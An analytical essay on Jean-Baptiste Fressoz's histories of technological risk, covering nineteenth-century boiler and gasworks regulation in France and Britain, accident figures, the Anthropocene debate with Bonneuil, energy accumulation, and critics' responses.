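Fressoz's claim that the standard legalised a contested technology fits steam in one sense, since these rules replaced a ban. But the rules came before the industry was established. France had only about two hundred steam engines in the early 1820s, and none had caused an accident there. Fressoz emphasises this in the World Bank paper and suggests that being behind Britain allowed France to regulate early.

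### Britain without a standard

Britain had thousands of boilers and several dozen gasworks by 1817, when Parliament rejected a bill to standardise steamboat boilers. A new rule would have meant either rebuilding old equipment or giving the owners of old equipment an unfair advantage, the same dilemma that the French academicians faced over one gasholder. Owners also objected to inspectors on private property, and argued that rules would be out of date as soon as Parliament passed them and that nobody wants to blow up his own factory. They had a good example of a rule that went wrong in the City of London's 1820 order to a gasworks to stop dumping liquid waste in the Thames. The company switched to a drier method of purifying its gas, which protected the fish but sent dirtier and more dangerous gas to its customers.

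The British approach worked poorly for gas. The Brick Lane works in London stored gas in old beer barrels, the Whitechapel works used huge sacks, and a Manchester owner floated gasholders in a pond to save the cost of a tank. Fressoz considers the first Paris plants much safer, although Britain had a twenty-year start and cheaper iron. He bases this comparison on how companies built their works and gives no accident rates for gas. Customers complained loudly in the 1850s, and London acquired a Board of Gas in 1872, after the Nine Elms explosion.

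In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn and other Manchester industrialists founded the Manchester Steam Users Association, hoping to prevent boiler explosions before the government stepped in. A qualified engineer inspected each member's boilers five times a year. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance, fearing that owners who expected compensation would grow careless. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to set up an insurance company. It covered more than 10,000 boilers by 1865, while the association never covered more than about 2,000 in the 1860s.

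That company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 to insure it, so its customers were mostly paying for inspection. The premium depended mainly on the boiler's age. The company's engineers went inside the boiler to look for corrosion and proposed repairs, whereas a French mining engineer came once a year and checked from the outside that the compulsory devices were there. The British system therefore relied on more than trust in the owners, since the insurer lost money when a boiler exploded.

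### What the accident figures can show

The historian Peter Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reproduces figures that a parliamentary committee published in 1870. They record 104 boiler explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. The early numbers are almost certainly too low, and better recording accounts for part of the rise. Still, deaths grew faster than steam power did. From 1863 to 1868, boilers killed 390 people in Britain, compared with 244 passengers killed in railway accidents.

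For the 1860s Fressoz estimates about 6 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers in both France and Britain, but only about 2 for the British boilers that insurers inspected. He also gives rates for 1882 to 1892, and dividing the deaths by the explosions gives the last column:

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
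| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 0.98 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.45 |

By then, boilers exploded about equally often in France and Britain, but the average French explosion killed twice as many people. The United States had no safety standard for boilers on land, and insurers there had few customers. Many American boilers were also cheap machines in remote sawmills, so the missing rules may not fully explain the difference.

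British accident rates are uncertain because nobody counted all the boilers. Insurers guessed there were 80,000 to 90,000 in the 1860s. Bottomley argues in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* that steam was more widespread than historians had thought, which would mean the true accident rate was lower. The death tolls also conflict. Fressoz cites 822 deaths from boiler explosions between 1852 and 1879, but the parliamentary figures give 710 for the 1860s alone. Insured boilers may have had a low accident rate partly because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance.

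A bigger problem is that Fressoz's yearly comparison of the two countries starts in 1864, and in January 1865 France abolished both the thickness rule and the compulsory annual visit by a mining engineer. The figures therefore reveal little about the four decades when France had a strict standard and Britain had none. Many French owners had also ignored the standard. In 1827 only four of the twenty boilers in the Haut-Rhin département had the fusible plates. Industrialists in Mulhouse, in the same département, refused to apply the rules strictly because nobody could check a locked valve for sticking. One complaint, in a French manual of 1830, was that obeying the rules protected owners in law, while most accidents came from poor maintenance.

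The two systems later converged. French owners set up inspection associations modelled on Manchester's, and from 1880 the law required yearly internal and external inspections but did not specify who should do them. The evidence suggests that regular inspection by people who stood to lose from a boiler explosion worked better than prescribing a fixed shape that officials rarely checked.

### A perfect machine and a careless worker

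The French Civil Code of 1804 made people pay for damage they caused only if they were at fault. Fault was hard to establish after a boiler explosion. The fireman who tended the boiler was often dead and the workshop in ruins, and the cause might be some combination of worn metal, bad design, haste and neglect. Fressoz argues that safety standards made it easier to assign fault. Once the state had certified a machine as safe, investigators had reason to look for the person who had misused it.

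The mining engineers who investigated explosions recognised four accepted causes: an overloaded safety valve, too little water, faulty construction and worn plates. They left only 4 of the 58 explosions between 1827 and 1848 unexplained, although scientists had no agreed theory of the more mysterious ones. Their reports sometimes noted that the fireman had been drunk or asleep, or had led a "bad life". An official instruction of 1824 described the ideal fireman as attentive, clean and sober, and reminded workers that a burst boiler would give them a cruel death.

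These engineers blamed workers for a third of explosions, while English insurers in the 1850s blamed workers for one in ten. Both groups had an interest in who was blamed. French engineers were supposed to keep the boilers in their département safe, so it suited them better to blame a careless fireman than a worn-out machine. English insurers sold policies to owners, who needed insurance only if the law held them responsible.

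Fressoz's figures also limit this argument. The French engineers attributed the other two thirds of explosions to bad construction or maintenance, for which the owner was responsible. The central commission on steam engines sometimes rejected reports that made a forced case against a worker. Prosecutors hesitated to act on the engineers' findings, and judges did not think a breach of the rules was enough to convict anyone, because so many owners broke them. The standard shifted some blame to workers, but more in official reports than in the courts.

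In Britain, it was common for no one to be held responsible for a boiler explosion. Until the 1880s only a coroner's inquest could investigate one, and only if someone had died. Fairbairn complained that the juries understood nothing about boilers and almost always found "accidental death", a verdict that owners took as "a licence for a repetition of neglect". One factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four floors of workers. Fressoz notes in his lecture slides *L'Apocalypse joyeuse*, which share their title with his book, that Britain relied on the deodand before it turned to insurance. Under this old rule of English law, the owner of an object that had killed someone forfeited the object or its value. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846.

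Workers had their own explanation for the explosions. French enginemen disliked the locked valve and the fusible plates because these took control away from them. In 1852 a steamboat mechanic described captains who ordered manoeuvres that the mechanic knew were dangerous, and argued that the person in charge of the engine should be able to refuse. The statistics partly support the workers' explanation, since explosions rose and fell with the economy. When orders were plentiful, owners pushed their boilers harder and put off repairs.

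### Railway accidents and the law

On 8 May 1842 a locomotive axle broke on the Paris–Versailles line, and dozens of passengers died in France's first railway disaster. The axle was new and made of good iron. The Academy of Sciences debated whether the cause was rust, magnetism, a change in the structure of the metal, or tiny cracks caused by vibration, an explanation close to what engineers now call metal fatigue. Prosecutors charged the company and its officers with manslaughter. The company's lawyers argued that progress needs heroic sacrifice and compared the passengers to the soldiers of Valmy and Austerlitz. The prosecutor replied that engineers were welcome to be heroes, but not by sacrificing passengers. The experts contradicted one another so much that the court could not establish guilt, so the victims received no compensation.

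Writers on railways now stressed how unpredictable the system was. The engineer Félix Tourneux compared a moving train to an "unstable equilibrium" that the smallest force could upset. In *The Marvels of Industry*, Arthur Mangin attributed accidents to causes inherent in such a complex system, not to anyone's mistake. An 1840s cartoon by Honoré Daumier shows a railwayman who thinks he has saved a train by spotting a pin on the rail. Their concerns were a response to real wrecks, unlike the absurd medical fears that later legend attributes to early railway passengers.

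Fressoz concludes that railway accidents made the promise of infallible technology look outdated. But giving up the promise did not help the victims. Engineers could blame the operator if they claimed that a machine was perfect, or say nobody was to blame if they called it too complex to predict. Either way, the injured might get nothing, because they had to prove fault to be compensated.

In 1896 the Court of Cassation held the owner of a steam tug liable for its defective machinery, without proof of fault, after a boiler explosion killed the mechanic. A law of 1898 made employers pay fixed compensation for accidents at work, whoever was to blame, and workers gave up the right to sue for the full loss. An injured worker's compensation no longer depended on what an engineer wrote about the fireman's habits, and accidents became an ordinary insurable cost, as acid fumes had for the soda makers.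 Beck's idea that nineteenth-century risks were insurable relies on François Ewald's history of this change, *L'État providence* (1986). Fressoz objects that Beck applies this history to all the century's dangers, including those, such as Pauwels's gasholder, that opponents said no company would insure.

### After Fukushima

In *The Lessons of Disasters*, written eleven weeks after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Fressoz asks why people announce the end of an era after every disaster. Within about two weeks of the accident, *Le Monde* had published articles in which Beck declared that "the myth of progress and security" was heading for collapse and the social psychologist Harald Welzer said that the age of consumption and comfort was ending. Fressoz traces this optimism partly to an old religious expectation that catastrophe comes before a new world, and partly to a belief that people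 can suddenly change how they live. He traces it mainly to the social theory of the 1980s, which treats disaster as the moment when modern society finally recognises what it has made, so each new accident looks like the start of that awakening.

Fressoz writes that people have pronounced progress dead many times, as the American critic Lewis Mumford did in 1932 when he called it "the deadest of dead ideas". But after Fukushima, China and India confirmed plans for fifty reactors, the French government promoted its new reactor design, and the head of Toyota urged the Japanese to work hard to sustain growth. Fressoz gives several reasons why societies carry on as before. Governments of every party treat innovation as the route to prosperity, and private companies increasingly decide what scientists work on. Rich countries have moved much of their dirtiest production abroad, so their citizens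 see less of the damage. Green labels and carbon credits reassure consumers, although the auditors who certify the credits have little reason to be strict.

Fressoz wrote too early to see everything that followed. Within days of the essay, the German government decided to close all the country's reactors by 2022, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Japan ran no reactors for almost two years and has restarted only some. "Carry on as before" does not describe these large changes. But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, so the accident helped people who had been making the case for decades. The nineteenth-century reforms followed a similar course. London got its Board of Gas after more than ten years of petitions and lawsuits as well as an explosion, and the Manchester boiler owners organised inspections when they feared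 that Parliament would impose them.

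## The Anthropocene without a single "humanity"

Fressoz's studies of vaccines, soda works and boilers each follow one technology and the people who had to live with it. In *The Shock of the Anthropocene*, Bonneuil and Fressoz (2016) extend this approach to the whole planet, asking who decided to burn the coal and clear the land, and how they got past the objections. They argue that the standard history of the Anthropocene cannot answer these questions because its only actor is the human species. In that history, the species did the damage unknowingly, and the scientists who discovered it should now guide everyone else.

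### What they accept from the scientists

The two historians accept the measurements of Earth system science, which treats the air, oceans, ice, soils and living things as interacting parts of one system. Their book relies on this science heavily, and cites the rise of carbon dioxide from 280 parts per million before industrialisation to 400 in 2013. Fertiliser factories and the burning of fuel also put twice as much nitrogen into circulation as natural processes do, and large dams hold back about 15 per cent of the flow of the world's rivers.

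Bonneuil and Fressoz also accept that the Earth may respond abruptly. In *Thinking with Gaia* (2016), a chapter published separately, they argue that this undermines "sustainable development", which they think promises that people can safely trade a little more damage for a little more growth. Nobody can safely make that trade if a fishery or an ice sheet can collapse past some unknown point. They cite the ecologist Crawford Holling, who criticised the maximum sustainable yield on these grounds in 1973. They also dislike the word "crisis" because it suggests that the trouble will pass. They expect the Earth to take centuries at least to return to its earlier state, even if people cut their impact drastically.

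Scientists often present the curves of population, output, fertiliser use and emissions, which all rise together, as the causes of the Anthropocene. Bonneuil and Fressoz reply that these curves only measure the results of decisions, and that historians still have to find out who made those decisions. In 2011, Fressoz had already asked environmental historians to look less at damaged places and more at the economic, technical and political choices behind the damage.

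### The undivided "we"

Bonneuil and Fressoz counted ninety-nine uses of "human" or "humanity" in one leading article on the history of the Anthropocene. They joke that blaming the species might satisfy a polar bear who wanted to know what was disturbing its habitat, but it hides large differences between people. An average American uses thirty-two times as much energy and resources as an average Kenyan. One study they cite estimates that a child born into a rich family in a rich country will have a thousand times the carbon footprint of a child born into a poor family in a poor one. They prefer the geographer Erik Swyngedouw's word "Oliganthropocene", for an epoch that a small part of humanity brought about.

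In *De-intellectualising Criticism is Fundamental to Moving Forward*, a 2018 interview, Fressoz (2025) calls Anthropocene the "worst possible name" for the environmental crisis because it implies that there are simply too many people. He notes that between 1800 and 2000 the population grew sixfold, while energy use grew by a factor of 40 and capital by a factor of 134. These figures support his argument less than he thinks, because they mean that average energy use per person grew nearly sevenfold, so population and consumption per person contributed about equally to the increase. A footnote in the joint book provides better evidence, a negative correlation between population growth and greenhouse gas emissions from 1980 to 2005. The people whose numbers grew fastest were mostly not the people burning the fuel, a difference hidden by the world average.

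The book also reports that ninety companies account for 63 per cent of the carbon dioxide and methane emitted since 1850. Taylor's sympathetic review, *Against environmental awakening*, cites this figure against the idea that a universal "we" is responsible. Richard Heede, who calculated it, counted producers of fossil fuels and cement, including state-owned ones, and assigned to them the emissions from the fuel that their customers burned. The figure therefore shows how few organisations a government would need to regulate, but it does not show that the customers had no part in the damage.

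Bonneuil and Fressoz criticize Chakrabarty most sharply. In 2009 he wrote that a critique of capitalism "is not sufficient" for understanding human history once climate change has begun, and he gave the species a central place in his account. They treat this as abandoning the tools that historians need most, although he did not say the critique was useless. Chakrabarty has a point about consequences, since the warming will outlast whatever economic system caused it, but Bonneuil and Fressoz have the better case about causes.

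### Late awakening and expert rule

Bonneuil and Fressoz reject the idea that people became aware of environmental damage only recently. Their evidence for the years around 1800 is the fears people then had about forests, air and soil, and they extend the argument to the decades after 1945. In 1948 the Americans William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn published warnings about the state of the whole Earth which, according to the book, together sold between 20 and 30 million copies. In 1957 the American scientists Roger Revelle and Hans Suess wrote that human beings were carrying out a "large-scale geophysical experiment" by returning to the air carbon that rocks had stored for hundreds of millions of years. This is much closer to today's knowledge than anything written around 1800, although Revelle and Suess mainly hoped to learn about the climate from the experiment. The claim that people acted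 "knowingly" is therefore stronger for the second half of the twentieth century than for the industrial revolution.

Bonneuil and Fressoz object to the awakening story partly because of the remedy it suggests. If ignorance caused the damage, knowledge should cure it, and those who have it should lead. Crutzen wrote in one of the articles that introduced the word Anthropocene that scientists and engineers had to "guide society" towards sustainable management. He thought this might include geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, for instance by putting sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The idea dates from the Cold War. At a conference in Leningrad in 1961, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Budyko proposed dispersing particles high in the atmosphere, and a colleague suggested using 36 million tonnes of them to cut sunlight by 10 per cent. The two historians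 trace the confidence behind such schemes to the same period, when the superpowers surveyed the entire planet to guide missiles and track submarines. They warn of a "geopower", a kind of government that treats the Earth as a machine to regulate and citizens as a passive audience. Their own estimate of the premature deaths the sulphur would cause is loose, ranging from hundreds of thousands in one chapter to millions in another.

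Levy (2018), in *The Earth and us*, quotes Bonneuil and Fressoz's summary of the story they reject, an "errant human species and its redemption by science alone". They want many local experiments instead, including indigenous campaigns against mines, protest camps in the path of pipelines, and towns that organise themselves to use less. It is hard to see how these could limit a gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere. Fressoz's list in the 2018 interview is more conventional: leave carbon in the ground, ration emissions, reform taxes, and punish attacks on the environment as severely as attacks on people. Rationing carbon dioxide would still require experts to measure emissions and calculate the limit. Bonneuil and Fressoz concede in their book that the scientists' warnings are "absolutely essential", but they object to letting the scientists also choose the response.

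### Six other histories

The book has seven histories, each with an invented name for the epoch, instead of one history of the species. They cover energy (the "Thermocene"), war, consumption, the environmental grammars, ignorance, capitalism and resistance.

**Energy.** In 1902 American electric streetcars carried 5 billion passengers on some 35,000 kilometres of line. City councils distrusted the companies as monopolies and held them to contracts from the 1880s and 1890s. These fixed the fare at five cents and usually required the companies to maintain their routes, which took 23 per cent of their revenue in New York. The number of cars in the city rose from 40,000 in 1915 to 612,000 in 1927, so streetcar passengers were paying for roads that motorists used. In 1935 a federal law made electricity companies sell their streetcar divisions. General Motors, Standard Oil and the tyre maker Firestone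 bought up lines in about fifty cities through two small transport firms, and closed them or replaced them with buses. A court fined the companies $5,000 in 1949. The earlier rules mattered more than these purchases, since investors had turned away from streetcars in the 1920s, before General Motors bought any. In Germany, where the car industry was weak, the government of the 1920s taxed cars heavily to pay for public transport, and most tram companies passed into municipal hands.

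Armies choose equipment for its power, with little concern for fuel use, and civilian industry then adopts it. Fressoz's examples are aviation, motorways, pesticides, and the nylon in parachutes, which was later used for fishing line. Nylon is a poor example because American shops were selling nylon stockings in 1940, before the United States entered the war, so the military only enlarged an existing industry.

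**Consumption.** According to the book, almost 80 per cent of homes in Florida had solar water heaters by the early 1950s. Developers then built cheap prefabricated suburbs, and electricity companies marketed electric heating aggressively. General Electric threatened not to connect new estates whose developers offered other sources of power, and in 1968 Congress commissioned a study of such practices. All-electric houses were cheaper to build, but their buyers paid for the extra energy, and their "demand" for electric heating resulted from a deal they had no part in.

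The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say wrote in the early nineteenth century that natural wealth is inexhaustible and therefore "not the object of economic science". This view produced ignorance without anyone concealing a fact, because an economist who counts coal and soil as free gifts has no way to record their loss. It was also a choice, since contemporaries such as Chaptal were already worried about coal.

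**Capitalism.** After the Napoleonic wars, the British government imposed trade agreements on the newly independent states of South America. From the 1820s British traders and engineers bought copper mines in Chile and Peru. Ships carried coal out and brought ore back to Swansea, in Wales, which had both coal and the skill to smelt with it. Some of the copper was then shipped back to the country the ore came from. Between 1815 and 1880, five-sixths of British foreign investment went outside the formal empire, mainly into activities that emitted a lot of carbon dioxide. All in One Boat's *The Shock of the Anthropocene*, a favourable review of Bonneuil and Fressoz's book, criticises it for leaving out what Communist governments did to the environment. The omission weakens any claim that capitalism was the essential cause, because the Soviet Union built polluting heavy industry without private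 owners. Fressoz said in 2018 that if he had to choose one word it would probably be "Capitalocene", but that no single word is enough and the interaction of capitalism with war probably matters most.

**Resistance.** The chapter on resistance covers peasants who fought deforestation and the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines. The energy chapter shows more clearly how protest could affect the choice of fuel. Coal miners could halt a national economy by striking, and from the 1880s their strikes helped to win trade unions, wider voting rights and social insurance. Following the political theorist Timothy Mitchell, Bonneuil and Fressoz argue that the United States encouraged Europe to burn oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners. Pipelines and tankers need few workers, and American aid subsidised more than half of the petrol supplied to Europe in the first post-war decade.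 Fressoz has since rejected this argument because it assumes that oil replaced coal.

### Britain, the United States and the carbon record

Great Britain and the United States produced 60 per cent of all the carbon dioxide emitted up to 1900, 57 per cent up to 1950 and almost 50 per cent up to 1980. Bonneuil and Fressoz therefore suggest calling the epoch the "Anglocene". They also compare Britain with France, which had a similar population:

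| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon emitted up to 1913 | 6 billion tonnes | 1.5 billion tonnes |
| Output per person in 1913 | 20 per cent higher than in France | |
| Share of world emissions to date, 2008 | 10 per cent | 4 per cent |

Britain emitted four times as much carbon as France but became only a little richer. French industry was more dispersed and relied for longer on rivers, animals and human labour. Bonneuil and Fressoz conclude from this that heavy coal use was only one possible way to industrialise. The difference was partly geological, since French manufacturers had less coal to burn. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to treat Britain's path as a natural stage that every society had to pass through.

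Cumulative shares of emissions are the right measure for blame, because much of the carbon dioxide emitted long ago is still in the air, but they are a poor guide to who could cut emissions now. Pirani (2025) notes that China burns coal at fifteen times the rate of nineteenth-century Britain.

### Coal mines full of wood

The joint book already denied that the world had ever had an energy transition, in which one source replaces another. People had added coal to wood and oil to coal, and in 2014 they burned more coal than in any earlier year. In *More and More and More* (2024), Fressoz goes further and argues that each new source increased the need for the old ones. Bickhardt, in *The Accumulation of Energies*, quotes his phrase for this, a "symbiotic expansion of all energies".

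Coal and timber are Fressoz's best example. Coal mining needed wood, although coal is usually said to have freed industrial countries from their dependence on forests. Miners held up the roofs of their tunnels with wooden props, which were cheap and creaked before they broke, giving the men some warning. At the end of the nineteenth century, falling roofs killed one European miner in a thousand every year. Employers paid by the tonne of coal, so a miner earned nothing while he set props, and in the 1913 strike in Colorado the men demanded pay for this "dead work". As late as the 1990s, a shortage of props in China led miners to dig one-man shafts straight down to the seam, because they could not support long galleries. Railways, which ran on coal, also needed wooden sleepers.

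Oil followed the same pattern. The Arts Desk mentions the wooden derricks and barrels of the early industry, and the later pipelines and tankers, whose steel came from coal furnaces. Oil also helped people dig coal. From the 1970s, diesel machinery worked giant open pits in Wyoming, and American coal production did not peak until 2008.

Bickhardt reports that people now fell 2 billion cubic metres of wood a year, three times as much as a century ago. World population has roughly quadrupled in that time, so the average person uses about a quarter less wood. Wood's share of all energy has fallen much further, because coal, oil and gas grew faster. Shares alone would suggest that the age of wood is over, even though felling has tripled. The climate also responds to totals. Granado (2025), in a review also titled *More and More and More*, considers this insistence on absolute quantities crucial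 to the book.

Horses are another example. England had 1.29 million of them in 1811 and 3.28 million in 1901, after ninety years of steam power. Railways carried goods only as far as the station, and horses took them the rest of the way. Histories that focus on inventions describe the locomotive replacing the horse just as the number of horses began to rise sharply.

Such histories name an age after its newest machine and stop following the older ones. Fressoz, who owes this criticism to the historian David Edgerton, calls the habit "phasist". Dating an age by its invention also exaggerates how quickly the invention became important. In 1800 steam engines saved England less than a thousandth of its national output, and in 1868 sails still drove 92 per cent of British merchant shipping. Hindsight also affects which inventions people remember. Few people have heard of the Chinese stove of the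 period, though it used fuel more efficiently than European ones. Bonneuil and Fressoz argue that if English coal mines had begun to run out in 1800, historians would now celebrate the stove and mention the steam engine only in a footnote.

Fressoz's rule has limits. Steamships did replace sailing ships, and cars eventually replaced cart horses. Old sources persist mainly in the worldwide use of raw materials, while particular uses in particular countries have changed completely. His rule also undermines parts of the earlier book, which accepted Andreas Malm's argument that British cotton mills gave up water power for steam, although steam cost more, because the owners did not want to manage reservoirs jointly with their rivals. Fressoz now criticises both Malm and Mitchell for telling the story of energy in stages. The book's points about streetcars and national shares of emissions do not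 depend on that account.

### "Transition" as reassurance

If energy sources accumulated, someone had to invent the idea that they replace one another. In their joint book, Bonneuil and Fressoz dated the phrase "energy transition" to the late 1970s, when think tanks and government departments used it in place of the more worrying "energy crisis". Fressoz has since found it in a 1967 paper that the atomic scientist Harrison Brown gave at a conference on birth control. Nuclear scientists wanted governments to fund expensive, risky reactors, and a history in which each fuel gives way to the next made those reactors look like the natural next step. Oil companies adopted the word only later, which complicates Verso's summary of the idea's origin.

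Earlier graphs of energy use stacked the fuels on top of one another, so readers could see the total growing. Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist at a research institute near Vienna, plotted each fuel as a percentage of the whole. If a country gets 60 of its 100 units of energy from coal, and later 80 out of 200, coal falls from 60 to 40 per cent on this kind of graph, although the country is burning a third more of it.

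The economist William Nordhaus worked at the same institute in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper he concluded that there was "a comfortable amount of time" to do research and plan reductions in carbon dioxide if they proved necessary. He expected a new type of nuclear reactor to solve the problem by 2000. In 1982 Exxon's head of research said that the world had "entered an energy transition". None of these people denied the danger, and their reassurance fits Fressoz's idea of disinhibition.

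The word did not always have that effect. Bickhardt points to David Rose, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who used it in 1980 to argue that "we don't believe we can wait" and that economic and political systems had to change. Brown and his colleagues also wanted to leave fossil fuels behind. The delay came from assuming that new technology would replace those fuels on its own schedule, and people can talk about a transition without assuming that.

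### What accumulation implies for decarbonisation

Some French critics accused Fressoz of defeatism when the book came out, but Bickhardt defends him. Fressoz says that he is not criticising renewable energy, and that protecting the climate requires an "enormous amputation", which means giving up, within four decades, the fossil fuels that supply more than three quarters of the world's energy. Electricity, where wind and solar power help most, accounts for only 40 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. Aviation, shipping, steel, cement, plastics and fertiliser together produce more than a quarter of the total, and the fuel they use has no easy substitute.

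His history does not show that this amputation is impossible. For most of the period he covers, no government was trying to eliminate coal, so the record shows only that, worldwide, new fuels did not push out old ones unaided. What happens when states deliberately close mines and power stations is a separate question, and Fressoz himself calls the task unprecedented. In 2018 he went further and put the probability that "green innovation" would end the crisis at "close to zero", a more confident forecast than the past can support.

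In their joint book, Bonneuil and Fressoz offer one test of deliberate policy, and they get it wrong. They write that French emissions rose in the 1970s and 1980s even though France spent some 400 billion francs on nuclear power. Emissions actually fell by about a quarter between 1979 and 1990, as reactors replaced oil and coal in power stations. Britain is a more ambiguous case. It stopped generating electricity from coal in 2024, but the Drax power station in Yorkshire now burns wood pellets from North America, and Britain imports goods whose manufacture, mainly in Asia, uses tens of millions of tonnes of coal.

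These British examples come from the economic historian Adam Tooze, who reviewed Fressoz's *More and More and More* in the *London Review of Books*. Tooze accepts the book's account of the past but makes the most substantial criticism of applying it to the present. The book stops in the early 1990s, and Tooze argues that green technology has since begun to decarbonise parts of the energy system on a scale that would have seemed impossible until recently. The book also centres on Britain and the United States, while the growth in emissions and most of the investment in alternatives have moved to Asia, above all to China. Europe and the United States now produce less than a quarter of the world's emissions. Tooze wants an account of these "limited but significant" changes that does not assume a happy ending, and the book does not provide that account.

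Granado finds Fressoz's critique sharper than his alternatives, though she adds that he did not set out to write a plan for decarbonisation. Bickhardt notes scattered references to "sobriety" and "degrowth" (a planned reduction in consumption) but no scenario. In their joint book, Bonneuil and Fressoz had looked at countries that did cut energy use quickly. When Soviet oil stopped arriving in the 1990s, North Korea's harvests fell by half and between 600,000 and a million people died of famine. Cubans rationed food and electricity, took to bicycles, grew vegetables in the cities and lost an average of five kilos. Cuba's emissions fell from 10 million to 6.5 million tonnes in ten years. Bonneuil and Fressoz call this modest, but it is a cut of 35 per cent, close to the low end of the 40 to 70 per cent that the United Nations climate panel wanted from the world by 2050. Both countries lost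 their oil before they had a replacement, so their hardship is an argument for building the alternatives first.

Bickhardt also objects that Fressoz describes the miners' fight over unpaid propping in detail but leaves labour conflict out of his discussion of the climate, where he treats fairness mainly as a matter of who pays a carbon tax. Mine owners once made men choose between pay and safety, and employers later told fossil fuel workers to choose between jobs and the environment. Populist parties now benefit from the fear of losing work. Bickhardt thinks a policy to close mines will fail unless the workers have a say in what replaces the mines.

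## Does the historical pattern hold?

In the opening pages of *Happy Apocalypse*, Fressoz writes about "any innovation of real significance", a much broader category than the vaccines, soda works and boilers he studied. He argues that every such innovation must overcome moral reluctance, opposition and suspicion, and that the rules meant to contain its dangers "generally" ended up legitimising it. A handful of technologies in two countries can illustrate such a broad claim but cannot establish it. Reviewers have questioned him about this since 2012, and his own articles contain evidence for and against the claim.

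### The exchange with Barthe

Fressoz argues that past societies were reflexive, because they worried about new technologies and debated them. He also argues that neither past societies nor the present one has ever been truly reflexive, because they adopted the technologies anyway. Barthe opened his October 2012 review with this puzzle. He thought it would confuse some readers and that Fressoz barely explained it.

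He then resolved the puzzle in Fressoz's favour. People have long examined the dangers of machines, but rarely the committees, permits and standards that made those dangers acceptable. Both statements can be true because worry that never extends to these regulatory devices has no political effect. Anyone who wants a society to change course should therefore start with the regulatory devices.

Barthe found this coherent but not wholly convincing. He complained that the people behind the strategy remain vague, as in the phrase "those who brought modernity about", though he allowed that thin archives might explain this. Fressoz replied with a list of officials, committees and manufacturers. The list answers the complaint for individual cases but not for the general claim, because the trade bureau that Trudaine de Montigny ran in the 1770s and the vaccine committee of the 1800s had no common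 plan, and nobody brought "modernity" about as a whole.

Barthe also objected that a critic who presents himself as lucid needs everyone around him to be blind, and that the sociologists Fressoz cast in this role were not. They had spent years studying expertise, public consultation and regulation. If anything, one could accuse them of losing interest in the technical projects themselves. Fressoz answered that his target was the "risk society" thesis, not sociologists in general, and that he had never claimed to have invented the notion of a device, which he credits to the philosopher Michel Foucault. Beaurain, who admired the book, also found this part thin and regretted that the last chapter did not engage with the sociology of risk conceptually.

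Barthe and Fressoz disagreed mainly about the present. Barthe pointed to disputes over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and mobile phones, in which participants question everything, including how scientists produce knowledge, what officials use experts for and whose side social scientists are on. He wrote that societies had never been so critical and that Fressoz's book was part of the trend. Modernity may always have been reflexive, but in his view it had become more so.

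Fressoz replied that the world economy had been growing more carbon-intensive since 2010, companies were rushing into shale gas, and governments had backed down at the climate and environment summits in Copenhagen, Cancún and Rio. He also suggested that Barthe had a stake in the matter. With Michel Callon and Pierre Lascoumes, Barthe had written *Agir dans un monde incertain* (2001), which proposed a "technical democracy" where ordinary people would help investigate technologies and decide on them. Fressoz thought the idea might have worked against the nuclear planners of the 1970s. But he argued that by the 1980s lobbies from tobacco to oil were manufacturing false controversies, and that patient joint inquiry is little use against opponents who argue in bad faith. He quoted Lascoumes, who had watched the fight over genetically modified crops and conceded a few weeks earlier that people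 who called him, Callon and Barthe kindly idealists had not been entirely wrong.

Barthe was talking about the amount of criticism and Fressoz about what happens to the environment, and criticism and emissions can grow together. Neither measured reflexivity over time, but Boudia and Jas provide some of the missing history. National laws on dangerous activities multiplied from about 1870, and expertise went through an unprecedented "boom" after 1945, much of it in new international bodies. Far more people now look for dangers for a living than in 1820. But an expert committee is also one of Fressoz's devices, so the same institutions are evidence for both men's arguments.

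A better test is whether people now criticise the devices themselves, and some do. France has a national commission that organises public debates on large projects. In *Comment arrêter le progrès*, a 2016 review of François Jarrige's history of resistance to technology, Mabi reports that opponents see these debates as a way of getting round their criticism. In 2013 opponents stopped the commission's meetings on a planned nuclear waste store. These protesters had reached Fressoz's conclusion about consultation on their own, which supports Barthe's claim of an increase but does not show that the increase changes many decisions.

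Later reviewers have tended to find the book's cases more convincing than its conclusions. According to the abstract of Siegfried Evens's review in *Technology and Culture* (October 2025), Evens praises the book's empirical depth and considers it essential reading for historians of technology and the environment, but criticises its broader claims and narrow geography. The geography matters because France and Britain handled the same machines differently. With only two countries, it is hard to say whether a given practice was typical of industrial societies or specific to French administration.

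### Safer technologies and legal technologies

In his 2007 article on Beck, Fressoz argued that resistance had "in every case" been crucial in shaping safer technologies. By 2012 he was stressing rules that gave legal cover to technologies already in place. In 2014 he combined the two ideas, writing that the first safety standards both controlled risk and legalised it. He still held both views in April 2026, when he said in an interview with Cambise, François-Mansuy and colleagues, in *Beyond "Transitionism"*, that safety standards were "undeniably useful" but also made the risks more acceptable and legitimised industrialisation.

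Both can be true because one concerns how dangerous each machine is, and the other concerns whether and where anyone may install it. The neighbours of the Paris gasholder wanted it removed, but they got a safer gasholder that the law now protected.

Whether people were better off with a safety standard depends partly on how many boilers owners would have installed without it, which nobody knows. Suppose a standard halves the accidents per boiler but also quiets the neighbours' objections, so that owners install three times as many boilers as they could have without it. Accidents then rise by half. If owners would have installed just as many boilers anyway, accidents fall by half. The effect on the safety of each machine and the effect on the number of machines therefore have to be estimated separately, and Fressoz's argument about legitimation concerns the number of machines.

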